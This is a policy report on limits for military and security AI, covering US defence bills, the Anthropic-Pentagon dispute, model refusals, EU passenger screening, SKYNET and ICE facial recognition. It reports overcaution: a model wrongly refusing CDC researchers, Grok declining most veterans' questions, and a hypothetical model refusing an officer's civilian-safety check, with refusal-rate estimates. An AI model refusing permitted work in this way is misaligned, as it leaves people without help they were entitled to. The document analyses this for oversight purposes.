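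The House Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon's AI policy to also cover software that supports or significantly shapes how operations are planned, targets developed, weapons chosen and strikes recommended, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That would close much of the gap in the directive. The bill would also create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents. But the committee also wanted a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

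The House passed its bill, which includes the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier. The Senate version would authorise a command for autonomous systems and a department-wide environment for AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

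The law firm Greenberg Traurig was still tracking the defence bills in mid-November (*Defense Readout*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses, so the new majority could write a stronger version or drop the provision in a compromise.

### Israeli, British and NATO rules

Israel's defenders describe restrictions that combine several of the forms in the table. According to *JUSTICE*, the military's standing procedures confine AI systems to the intelligence-gathering phase, early in the targeting process. Later stages include corroboration and a review by legal advisers, who check the facts as well as the law. The commander is supposed to consider the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and intercepted communications before applying professional judgment.

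A staff that followed these steps would catch many stale or mistaken entries. But the restriction to the intelligence phase still allows a system to influence which people and buildings the military considers, because the military chooses them in that phase. The restriction also doesn't fit Fire Factory, which helps plan strikes on targets officers have already accepted. And the military can loosen an internal rule without telling anyone, as the Washington Post's sources said it did with the corroboration rule for Lavender at the start of the Gaza war.

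Britain's JSP 936 is also internal policy. It binds the Ministry of Defence's staff, but the ministry can revise it without a vote in Parliament. NATO allies agreed on principles for responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This is a political commitment, and each ally decides how to write it into its own orders.

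### International commitments

| Text | What it contains on limits or stopping | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military | Yes, its parties; the rule is also customary law |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | No |
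| Outcome documents of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI (2023, 2024 and 2026) | General commitments on responsible use | No |
| Paris Declaration (2025) | Human control in AI-enabled weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 (2025) | Talks among states and others, held in Geneva in June 2026 | No |

The binding rule applies to individual attacks, not to the software that recommends targets. If a drone shows children in the yard of a proposed target, the commander has to call off that strike. The Protocol doesn't expressly require the commander to check which other buildings the software flagged for the same reason. The general duty to verify targets arguably does require this, because an officer who knows about a fault can no longer rely on the recommendations it may have affected.

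The political texts mostly call for the ability to deactivate a system, which a state can have and never use. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticises the texts' abstract language of "responsibility" and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states guarantee reliable data, human control and transparency. Human Rights Watch also argues that withdrawing a prematurely fielded system is not enough, because the system has already been tested on the people it harmed.

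That last argument is strong for untested systems, but a general moratorium is harder to defend for a tested detector that finds tanks in open desert, where human observers may do worse. The moratorium's wording would still allow some protective uses, such as software that warns of a school near a target, because a warning is not the basis for an attack.

### A mandatory stop after grave civilian harm

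Hudson proposes a narrower rule, under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public account of what the system did. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team that exceeds its "error budget" stops releasing new features until it has understood the problem. He also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has recommended re-testing or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

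The best reason for such a rule is that software repeats its mistakes. An officer's misreading of one photograph may cause only one error, but if a database lists a clinic as a barracks because nobody has updated the district's records since 2019, the next strike there may go wrong in the same way. A pause gives the staff time to find other outdated entries. An automatic rule also takes the initial decision to pause away from the commander, who may have approved the strike and still has a target list to finish.

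One argument for leaving suspension to commanders is that they know what harm it could do. Troops under fire may depend on the system to find the guns shelling them, and the older methods could kill more civilians. An enemy could also try to stage or exaggerate an incident to get the system shut down. Under both US doctrine and NSPM-11, commanders are accountable for how they use these tools, so it would be odd to take the decision away from them.

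A single incident is also weak evidence of the overall error rate. In the Iran campaign, US forces carried out about 340 strikes a day. Suppose a system leads to one grave mistake in every 5,000 strikes, and the military knew and accepted that rate when it approved the system. At that pace, such a mistake would happen about every 15 days, even if the system worked exactly as tested. If the military suspended all AI-supported strikes for a week after each one, the system would be out of use for about a third of the campaign.

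Hudson's limit to comparable missions avoids much of this loss. If the faulty class is fixed sites nominated from old database entries, and these make up a tenth of all strikes, pausing only that class would prevent about 3 percent of the strikes. Strikes on buildings can usually wait a week because buildings don't move, and the search for missile crews about to fire would continue. However, nobody may know on the first day which class the mistake belongs to. Pausing all strikes on fixed sites for perhaps two or three days would give investigators time to find out.

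The proposal doesn't specify who decides whether evidence is credible and harm is grave. If the command decides, the pause isn't really automatic. A fixed trigger would work better, such as a strike on a place on the no-strike list or ten reported civilian deaths that the command cannot rule out within 48 hours. A higher commander could have the power to lift the pause early, in writing and for a few days at a time. This would address the objection about troops under fire and leave a record of who chose to continue.

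A pause is only possible if the staff can work without the software. A command that has replaced a targeting staff of 2,000 with a Maven cell of 20 can't bring the others back in a week. During a pause it would have to strike far fewer targets, which commanders will resist most when they are short of time. Regular exercises with the system switched off would show how many targets the staff can still verify, and so how large a pause the command could order without losing the ability to protect its own troops.

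## Limits set by suppliers and refusals by models

The company that makes a model can also limit its use by writing restrictions into a contract, training the model to decline certain requests or refusing to supply it. Most of these methods become less effective once the model runs on a classified network, where the company can't see what users ask. The best public account of this comes from the litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Much of the technical evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, but the government did not rebut it.

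### What a supplier controls after delivery

| Means | On a commercial service | Claude Gov on a classified network | What Anthropic can see there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer agrees not to use the model for listed purposes | The same, with fewer prohibitions | Nothing directly |
| Negotiated contract terms | Add or remove limits for one customer | The same; no software enforces them | Only what the customer or a partner reports |
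| Training | Teaches the model to decline some requests | Still works, because it is part of the model | No refusals, unless users report them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software checks requests and answers and can step in | None that can step in | Nothing |
| Monitoring | The company can detect use it considers harmful | Software gives each prompt a risk score | Neither the prompts nor the scores |
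| Withdrawal of service | The company closes the account | The company can't shut down an installed copy, but can decline to supply the next one | Whether the customer wants another version |

Training is the only technical limit in the table that still affects answers after delivery. Anthropic cannot patch an installed model like ordinary software. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then has to install. Before each replacement, cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback. The Pentagon can therefore look for unwanted refusals before anyone depends on the model, but it will find only those that its test prompts provoke.

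Contract terms are hard to police because the supplier mostly has to rely on the customer's word. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another Pentagon software vendor. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the legality or morality of the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as a sign of hostility. If a supplier can't see how its model is used and can't safely ask, its contract limits depend almost entirely on the military's lawyers and inspectors.

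Anthropic's remaining leverage is access to its next model. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so it needs suppliers to cooperate several times a year. If a supplier stops cooperating, the military still has a working copy of the current model, but that copy slowly falls behind newer ones.

### What the companies' terms say about targeting

None of the limits that Anthropic or OpenAI has publicly insisted on forbids software from proposing a target to an officer who decides.

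| Supplier | Stated limits on Pentagon use | A target proposal that a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans | Outside both limits |
| OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons; no mass domestic surveillance; no high-stakes automated decisions | Apparently allowed if a person really decides |
| Google and xAI | No comparable list for Pentagon contracts appears to be public | Presumably allowed if the law allows it |
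| Palantir | No comparable list for Pentagon contracts appears to be public | Allowed; the Maven Smart System exists for this |

The California court's order describes Anthropic's limits and notes that the company's military policy of January 2026 expressly permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Michael described broader restrictions in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have meant the commercial policy or terms that Anthropic had offered to drop, since the court found that the company agreed to remove most restrictions but insisted on keeping two.

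OpenAI published its limits on military AI in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company wrote that its role is to "help inform" decisions, "not make them alone". The limits include a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, which could matter for targeting. If an officer approves hundreds of strikes at 20 seconds each, a critic could argue that the software is in effect deciding, and OpenAI doesn't say in its summary how much human review is enough.

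OpenAI's list of limits is longer than Anthropic's, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's and punished Anthropic. The wording may explain why. A clause that bans autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already does so would add no new restriction on the military, unlike a clause that applies regardless of the law. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was writing about a competitor on the day the Pentagon cut ties with his company.

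The Pentagon's standard contract clause is a better guide to the uses Google, xAI and Palantir allow than any company slogan. In his January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In February he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. In 2025, Google had also dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A company that accepts every lawful use can still deliver a model that refuses many of them. In EdgeRunner's test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning switched on, declined most of the veterans' questions.

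### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March.

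Amodei defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use a lawful tool. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

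On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force the company to provide its services without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

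The government then took three measures:

- **A ban across the government.** On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.
- **A boycott by contractors.** About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
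- **A formal designation.** On 3 March he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. In its preliminary injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied this label to a domestic company.

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, wanted an approval role in operational decisions and had become hostile in the press. He later said the "approval role" referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the arrangement was bad, because nobody should have to call a supplier during an attack. Yet on 4 March, two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the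 two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March. The California court suspended all three measures on 26 March. On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a war. Meanwhile, US forces used Claude in Iran. This suggests that officers considered the immediate risk tolerable, though the Pentagon's fears may still have been sincere, since a staff can't replace software on the day a war begins.

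On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, as Kane and Chaudhry reported. The approvals weakened any single company's bargaining position. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

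### Two courts, two laws

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
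| Anthropic's influence over Claude | No access after delivery; no evidence that it would sabotage a new version | Training and possible updates are enough |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural errors | Serious | Harmless |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

The rulings are compatible on what the laws mean but conflict over why the government acted. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute the California court's reading of Section 3252 or its finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

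The appeals court also drew a different conclusion from the technical evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could by itself constrain military operations. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

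Part of the evidence for this was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California order describes such an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave, but it shows that a supplier may learn of wrongful refusals only after they have obstructed legitimate work.

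The appeals court majority considered only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, not whether Claude is riskier than its competitors, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. All the large commercial models have some training to refuse, so models from the Pentagon's new suppliers could also fail by refusing a task.

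### The position in December 2026

The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Contractors need not do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing, as Mondaq notes. The California court's permanent injunction blocks the first designation and the wider ban, so other government agencies can still buy from the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. No decision was public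 by early December.

Asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not for "war activities", which leaves room for other uses. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that on 1 December Anthropic made its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's cloud for US government work. Only public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's vetting can use it. Vetting is a practical limit for a supplier that can't monitor later use, because it takes place before the supplier hands over the model.

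### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, bars companies from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. It also calls for ending contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy.

The first provision forbids something that Anthropic already can't do to an installed copy of Claude Gov. It matters more for models that a supplier runs on its own servers, where the company could suddenly cut off a customer or change the model. A military that depends on such a service needs this protection, but the rule could also delay repairs. A supplier that discovered its model was marking schools as military targets would have to wait for permission before changing it. The government could solve this by approving emergency repairs in advance, on condition that the supplier tells every affected command what it changed.

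The provision does little about refusals that a developer trained into a model before delivery, because the supplier changes nothing when the model later declines a request. Only testing would reveal these refusals. But if a new version refuses more often, the Pentagon can test it and keep the old one.

The second provision is milder than what happened to Anthropic, which the government blacklisted over a single contract dispute. But "repeatedly" is open to interpretation. If a company asked for the same limit in three negotiations, an official could count three offences, though the company was arguably only bargaining. The provision would be clearer to suppliers if the government applied it only to conduct after a contract is signed, such as cutting off a service without permission.

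### Whether the government or the maker should set limits

The case for the government starts from accountability, because voters can remove a president and courts can review his orders, but nobody elects an AI company's board. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made a similar argument in April, after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, writing in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and then reserves control over lawful uses.

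This argument depends on the law covering the uses that matter, and it covers them only in part. US law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy. Surveillance law mostly predates software that can combine millions of individually harmless records into a profile of each person. "Lawful" can therefore include uses that Congress never considered. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because voters can't punish a decision they don't know about.

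Whether a supplier's limit amounts to the "veto power" over military decisions that Hegseth described depends on how easily the government can get a model without that limit. A government that can buy from eight companies loses little when one declines. It would lose much more if all eight insisted on the same limit, or if it had built its operations around one model and needed months to replace it. Lawfare questioned the government's response but acknowledged some real concerns about Claude's reliability as a supplier. The Pentagon made those concerns worse by depending on a single approved supplier, and could address them by buying from others.

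The argument for letting a supplier set limits is that it knows how its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed, and an air force that flies faster does so against advice. Amodei wrote in January that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Later tests gave this some support, since one of Anthropic's models marked a school as a target in most trials. But Anthropic can't see classified prompts and doesn't run the Pentagon's tests, so the military may know more about how well Claude does a particular military task. A limit based on reliability should also lapse when good evidence shows that a newer model can do the job.

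Concerns about reliability support one of Anthropic's two limits well, but not its limit on mass surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but a perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance more effective and more worrying. His main objection to mass surveillance was moral and political. A company can decline to sell on such grounds, as Google did in 2018 when it announced that it would not renew its Maven contract, but it can't claim that its engineering expertise settles the question.

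Both Thayer and the California court accept that a supplier may decline a contract and that the government may choose another supplier. They differ over whether the government may also shut the company out of its supply chain. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that no company can commit to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a supply-chain designation. That slightly overstates the ruling, since OpenAI has published limits and kept its contracts. But the designation does make it risky for a supplier to state a limit openly and refuse to drop it.

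### When a model refuses during an operation

Suppose soldiers report a rocket crew setting up beside a row of houses. A targeting officer asks a language model which of 40 recent reports mention people in those houses. The model refuses because the request concerns an attack. Reading the reports by hand would take 20 minutes, and the crew will be ready to fire in five. The officer can let the crew fire, which may kill people in the town it is aiming at, or strike without knowing who is in the houses. In this case the refusal removes a check that might have protected civilians.

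Even a low refusal rate is a problem in a long operation. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 200, and refusals are independent, a staff that makes 200 requests has a 63 percent chance of at least one refusal:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At a refusal rate of one in 2,000, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but testers would need around 6,000 trials without a refusal to show that the rate is that low. Refusals in real use also tend to cluster, because similar wording triggers them. Every team that uses the model may then lose the same function on the same day.

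Claude Gov has no software that enforces Anthropic's usage policy, so a contractual ban on autonomous warfare can't block an officer's request during an operation. Lawyers and planners can read the ban beforehand and choose other software for the forbidden task. Removing the ban from the contract also wouldn't change the refusals trained into the model. The Pentagon's fear of a refusal in combat is therefore a good reason to test models thoroughly, but not to object to a written limit.

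Written limits are easier to plan for only if they are clear. "No lethal autonomous warfare" is unclear about air-defence batteries with an automatic mode. A supplier and a command could settle such cases beforehand with a list of permitted and forbidden examples, and a named official could rule on new ones without calling the company. The supplier should also disclose which requests it has trained the model to decline. In California the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a model. Penalising suppliers for limits they declare gives them a reason to build limits in secretly instead.

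Military commands can prepare for the remaining refusals. The software should report a refusal plainly, because an evasive answer may look like a finding that there is nothing to report. A second approved model can take over a refused request, though it will help less if both developers trained their models to avoid the same words. Automatic switching is risky because some refusals are correct. If one model refuses to plan an attack on a hospital and the software silently passes the request to another, nobody considers the reason for the refusal. An officer should see the refusal before the second model answers, and the log should record who chose to continue.

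## Security agencies: watchlists, detention and surveillance

Police, border and intelligence agencies also act on automated matches and risk scores, though the consequences are usually easier to reverse than those of a strike. A match may lead an officer to search a suitcase, refuse someone entry, add a name to a watchlist, order surveillance or detain a suspect. One step can make the next more likely. Suppose an airline booking contains a phone number that once belonged to a wanted man. The software reports a match, and an officer questions the number's new owner before letting her go. The record of that interview may make the next officer more suspicious, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

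The law also demands more justification for acting against an individual outside armed conflict. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, but elsewhere human rights law allows officials to kill only as a last resort to protect life. It also prohibits arbitrary detention and requires surveillance to have a legal basis and be proportionate to its aim. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police who arrest a suspect need facts that would persuade an objective observer that the person may have committed an offence, and a judge must review the detention promptly. A high score is therefore not enough unless the officer can show what it is based on. Courts and oversight bodies can also bind an agency, whereas a military lawyer usually only advises a commander.

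### Passenger records and the EU Court of Justice

In June 2022, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, applied such standards to automated screening in case C-817/19. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the rules under which airlines send a national passenger information unit the booking data of every passenger entering or leaving the EU. The unit's software checks the data against databases and against criteria that suggest involvement in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review any match, called a hit, before the unit may pass the passenger's data to the police or another authority.

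The Court upheld the system but interpreted it narrowly:

- **Databases.** The unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. It may not search intelligence databases in general for anything suspicious.
- **Fixed criteria.** Officials must set the criteria in advance and review them regularly. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and must not discriminate, even indirectly.
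- **Human review.** Reviewers need clear, objective rules and must keep records. They may not forward a hit unless they find grounds for reasonable suspicion, and the authorities must give their conclusion preference over the software's.

The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It's less clear whether an agency could train a model once, freeze it and have officials approve it. The ruling's wording seems to allow this, since a frozen model doesn't modify itself. But the Court also objected that people may be unable to tell why an AI program produced a hit, which would undermine both the official's review and the passenger's right to challenge the decision. A frozen model can have the same problem. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, the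 Court's legal adviser had argued that human review is effective only if it is possible to understand the reason for a hit.

The Court took its error figure from a European Commission review. In 2018 and 2019, officials who checked the hits found that at least five out of six people the software identified had been wrongly matched. The figure covers only people the software flagged, so the share of all passengers it wrongly flagged could be far smaller. It also combines database matches with matches to the criteria, so it doesn't show which method made more mistakes. A hit that passed review could still be wrong, because the reviewer had decided only that the case needed further examination.

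*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that this error rate should be ample evidence that the system is unsuitable. The Court said that the errors limited the system's usefulness, but that the system had already identified passengers who posed a risk and that its suitability essentially depends on the human review working properly. That is reasonable if a hit only sends an official to compare two dates of birth, but if border guards detained everyone the software flagged, at least five of every six detentions would be mistakes.

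### What the SKYNET slides contain

SKYNET, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, used a machine-learned model. The public evidence is leaked slides from June 2012, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). NSA staff searched about 55 million *selectors* (phone identifiers) for phones whose users travelled and communicated like known couriers. These selectors had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

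The staff knew of only seven courier phones, each represented by a phone number and a SIM card identity. They removed one pair at a time, trained a model on the others and tested whether it could find the missing pair among 100,000 randomly chosen selectors. They assumed that none of these selectors belonged to couriers. They then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". The table gives the false-alarm rates at a threshold where the model missed half the couriers. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers.

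| Training data | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 | Scaled to 55 million | Precision with 1,000 courier selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | about 0.5% |
| Known couriers and reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | about 10% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly derives 99,000 false matches from the 0.18 percent rate. SiliconANGLE (2016) pairs the same total with 0.008 percent, but that rate gives about 4,400, so its figure is more than 20 times too high. Both outlets also treat the 55 million selectors as people, but someone with two SIM cards may appear twice. The lower total is also uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms in the test, and chance alone would allow anything from about 1,900 to 8,700 across the whole search. Neither total is a count of people the NSA placed on a list, because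 the slides report results only for the 100 and 500 highest-scoring selectors and for a few individual examples.

The small number of known couriers is a bigger problem. With seven examples, the true share of couriers the model missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, security researcher Jim Treinen said that such a small training set risked making the results look too optimistic. When the staff added phones from intelligence reports, they kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may have learned partly from the analysts' idea of how a courier travels.

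The staff also noted that 21 of the 500 top-scoring selectors were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had selected them for surveillance, whereas a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result is some evidence that the model could find phones that interested analysts, but it doesn't show that the analysts' suspicions were correct.

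One result shows how both could go wrong. Among the selectors that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief. A reporter who meets militants may travel much like one of their couriers. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies, and gives his number in TIDE, the US government's central database of suspected terrorists, so officials had apparently already listed him. An analyst who saw the high score and the database entry might have thought each confirmed the other.

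The slides describe preliminary results. They contain no mention of a strike on Zaidan or anyone else, and no explanation of how a score would lead to a decision to kill. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, a summary of another critique, connects the program with a former NSA and CIA director's remark that "we kill people based on metadata". That remark is good evidence that phone data contributed to some strikes, but it doesn't show that SKYNET's scores did. As Popular Science notes, nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA later refined the method or abandoned it.

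### Facial recognition by US immigration officers

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs and returns a possible name and immigration status. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, calls it a lawful tool and says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that they treat a match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that its holder was not a citizen. Illinois and Chicago challenged the scans in a lawsuit in January 2026. In a separate case in Oregon, a border official testified that the app had returned two different names for the same detained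 woman.

A high match threshold gives less protection against false matches when the software searches a large collection. Suppose it compares a face with 100 million photographs, and one comparison in a billion produces a false match. Someone who isn't in the collection would still have about a 10 percent chance of being matched with somebody who is. Checking other evidence would catch many such errors, and a birth certificate is particularly useful because it doesn't come from the face database. If Thompson's account is accurate, ICE allowed its officers to ignore the kind of evidence most likely to expose a false match.

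### National security exemptions

In the United States, the rules written specifically for these uses lasted less than two years. The White House set them out in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied President Biden's memorandum NSM-25. The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Agencies also couldn't let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country, or circulate intelligence based solely on AI output without a clear warning.

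The safeguards for high-impact uses covered biometric tracking, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, police action and decisions about entry to the country. Agencies first had to test the AI in realistic conditions and train staff not to rely on it too much. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time if the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to publish how many waivers they granted.

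The framework gave federal employees more protection than the people they investigated. If AI contributed to an adverse employment decision, the agency had to notify the employee and, where practicable, offer a way to appeal. A traveller the agency classed as a suspected terrorist had no equivalent right. The framework required complaint procedures, but people can complain only if they know or suspect that something has happened to them.

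NSPM-11 replaced these rules with a general ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which leaves most of the detail to other laws. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum ordered a replacement policy, which could protect travellers more than NSM-25 did if it adopts the civilian agencies' rules on human review and appeals. However, its drafters may decide that appeals are inappropriate for secret systems.

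The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service shares its software with police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act covers the police use. Software that assesses the security risk posed by people entering the EU counts as high-risk under the Act. Such software will require risk management and human oversight once the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

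The main argument for the exemption is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which don't want to disclose their methods to regulators. But the exemption covers some of the systems whose mistakes are hardest for outsiders to discover. The protections of the European Convention and national constitutions still apply, and so does the passenger-records ruling, because it interprets a different EU law.

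### Finding and correcting an error

Agencies have a legitimate reason to keep their criteria secret, since a real courier who learned which travel pattern had exposed him would change it. But someone flagged by mistake may be the only person who can explain the error. The woman with the wanted man's old phone number could show when she bought her SIM card, if somebody told her the number was the problem. People under covert surveillance usually don't know there is anything to correct.

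In 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued because they believed the US government had put them on its "Kill List", an informal name for the people it considers lawful targets for killing or capture. Zaidan relied partly on SKYNET. According to Courthouse News, the judge agreed with the government that Zaidan had not alleged a link between SKYNET and the list. To show such a link, he would probably have needed the secret records he was suing to challenge.

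Kareem said he had narrowly escaped five strikes, and the judge let three of his claims proceed. The government then argued that the case could not continue without disclosing state secrets, and the judge agreed (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al*, 2019). The appeals judges instead found that his complaint did not adequately show standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a sufficient personal injury to sue (Midpage, *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Haspel*, 2021). The courts never established whether either man was on the list.

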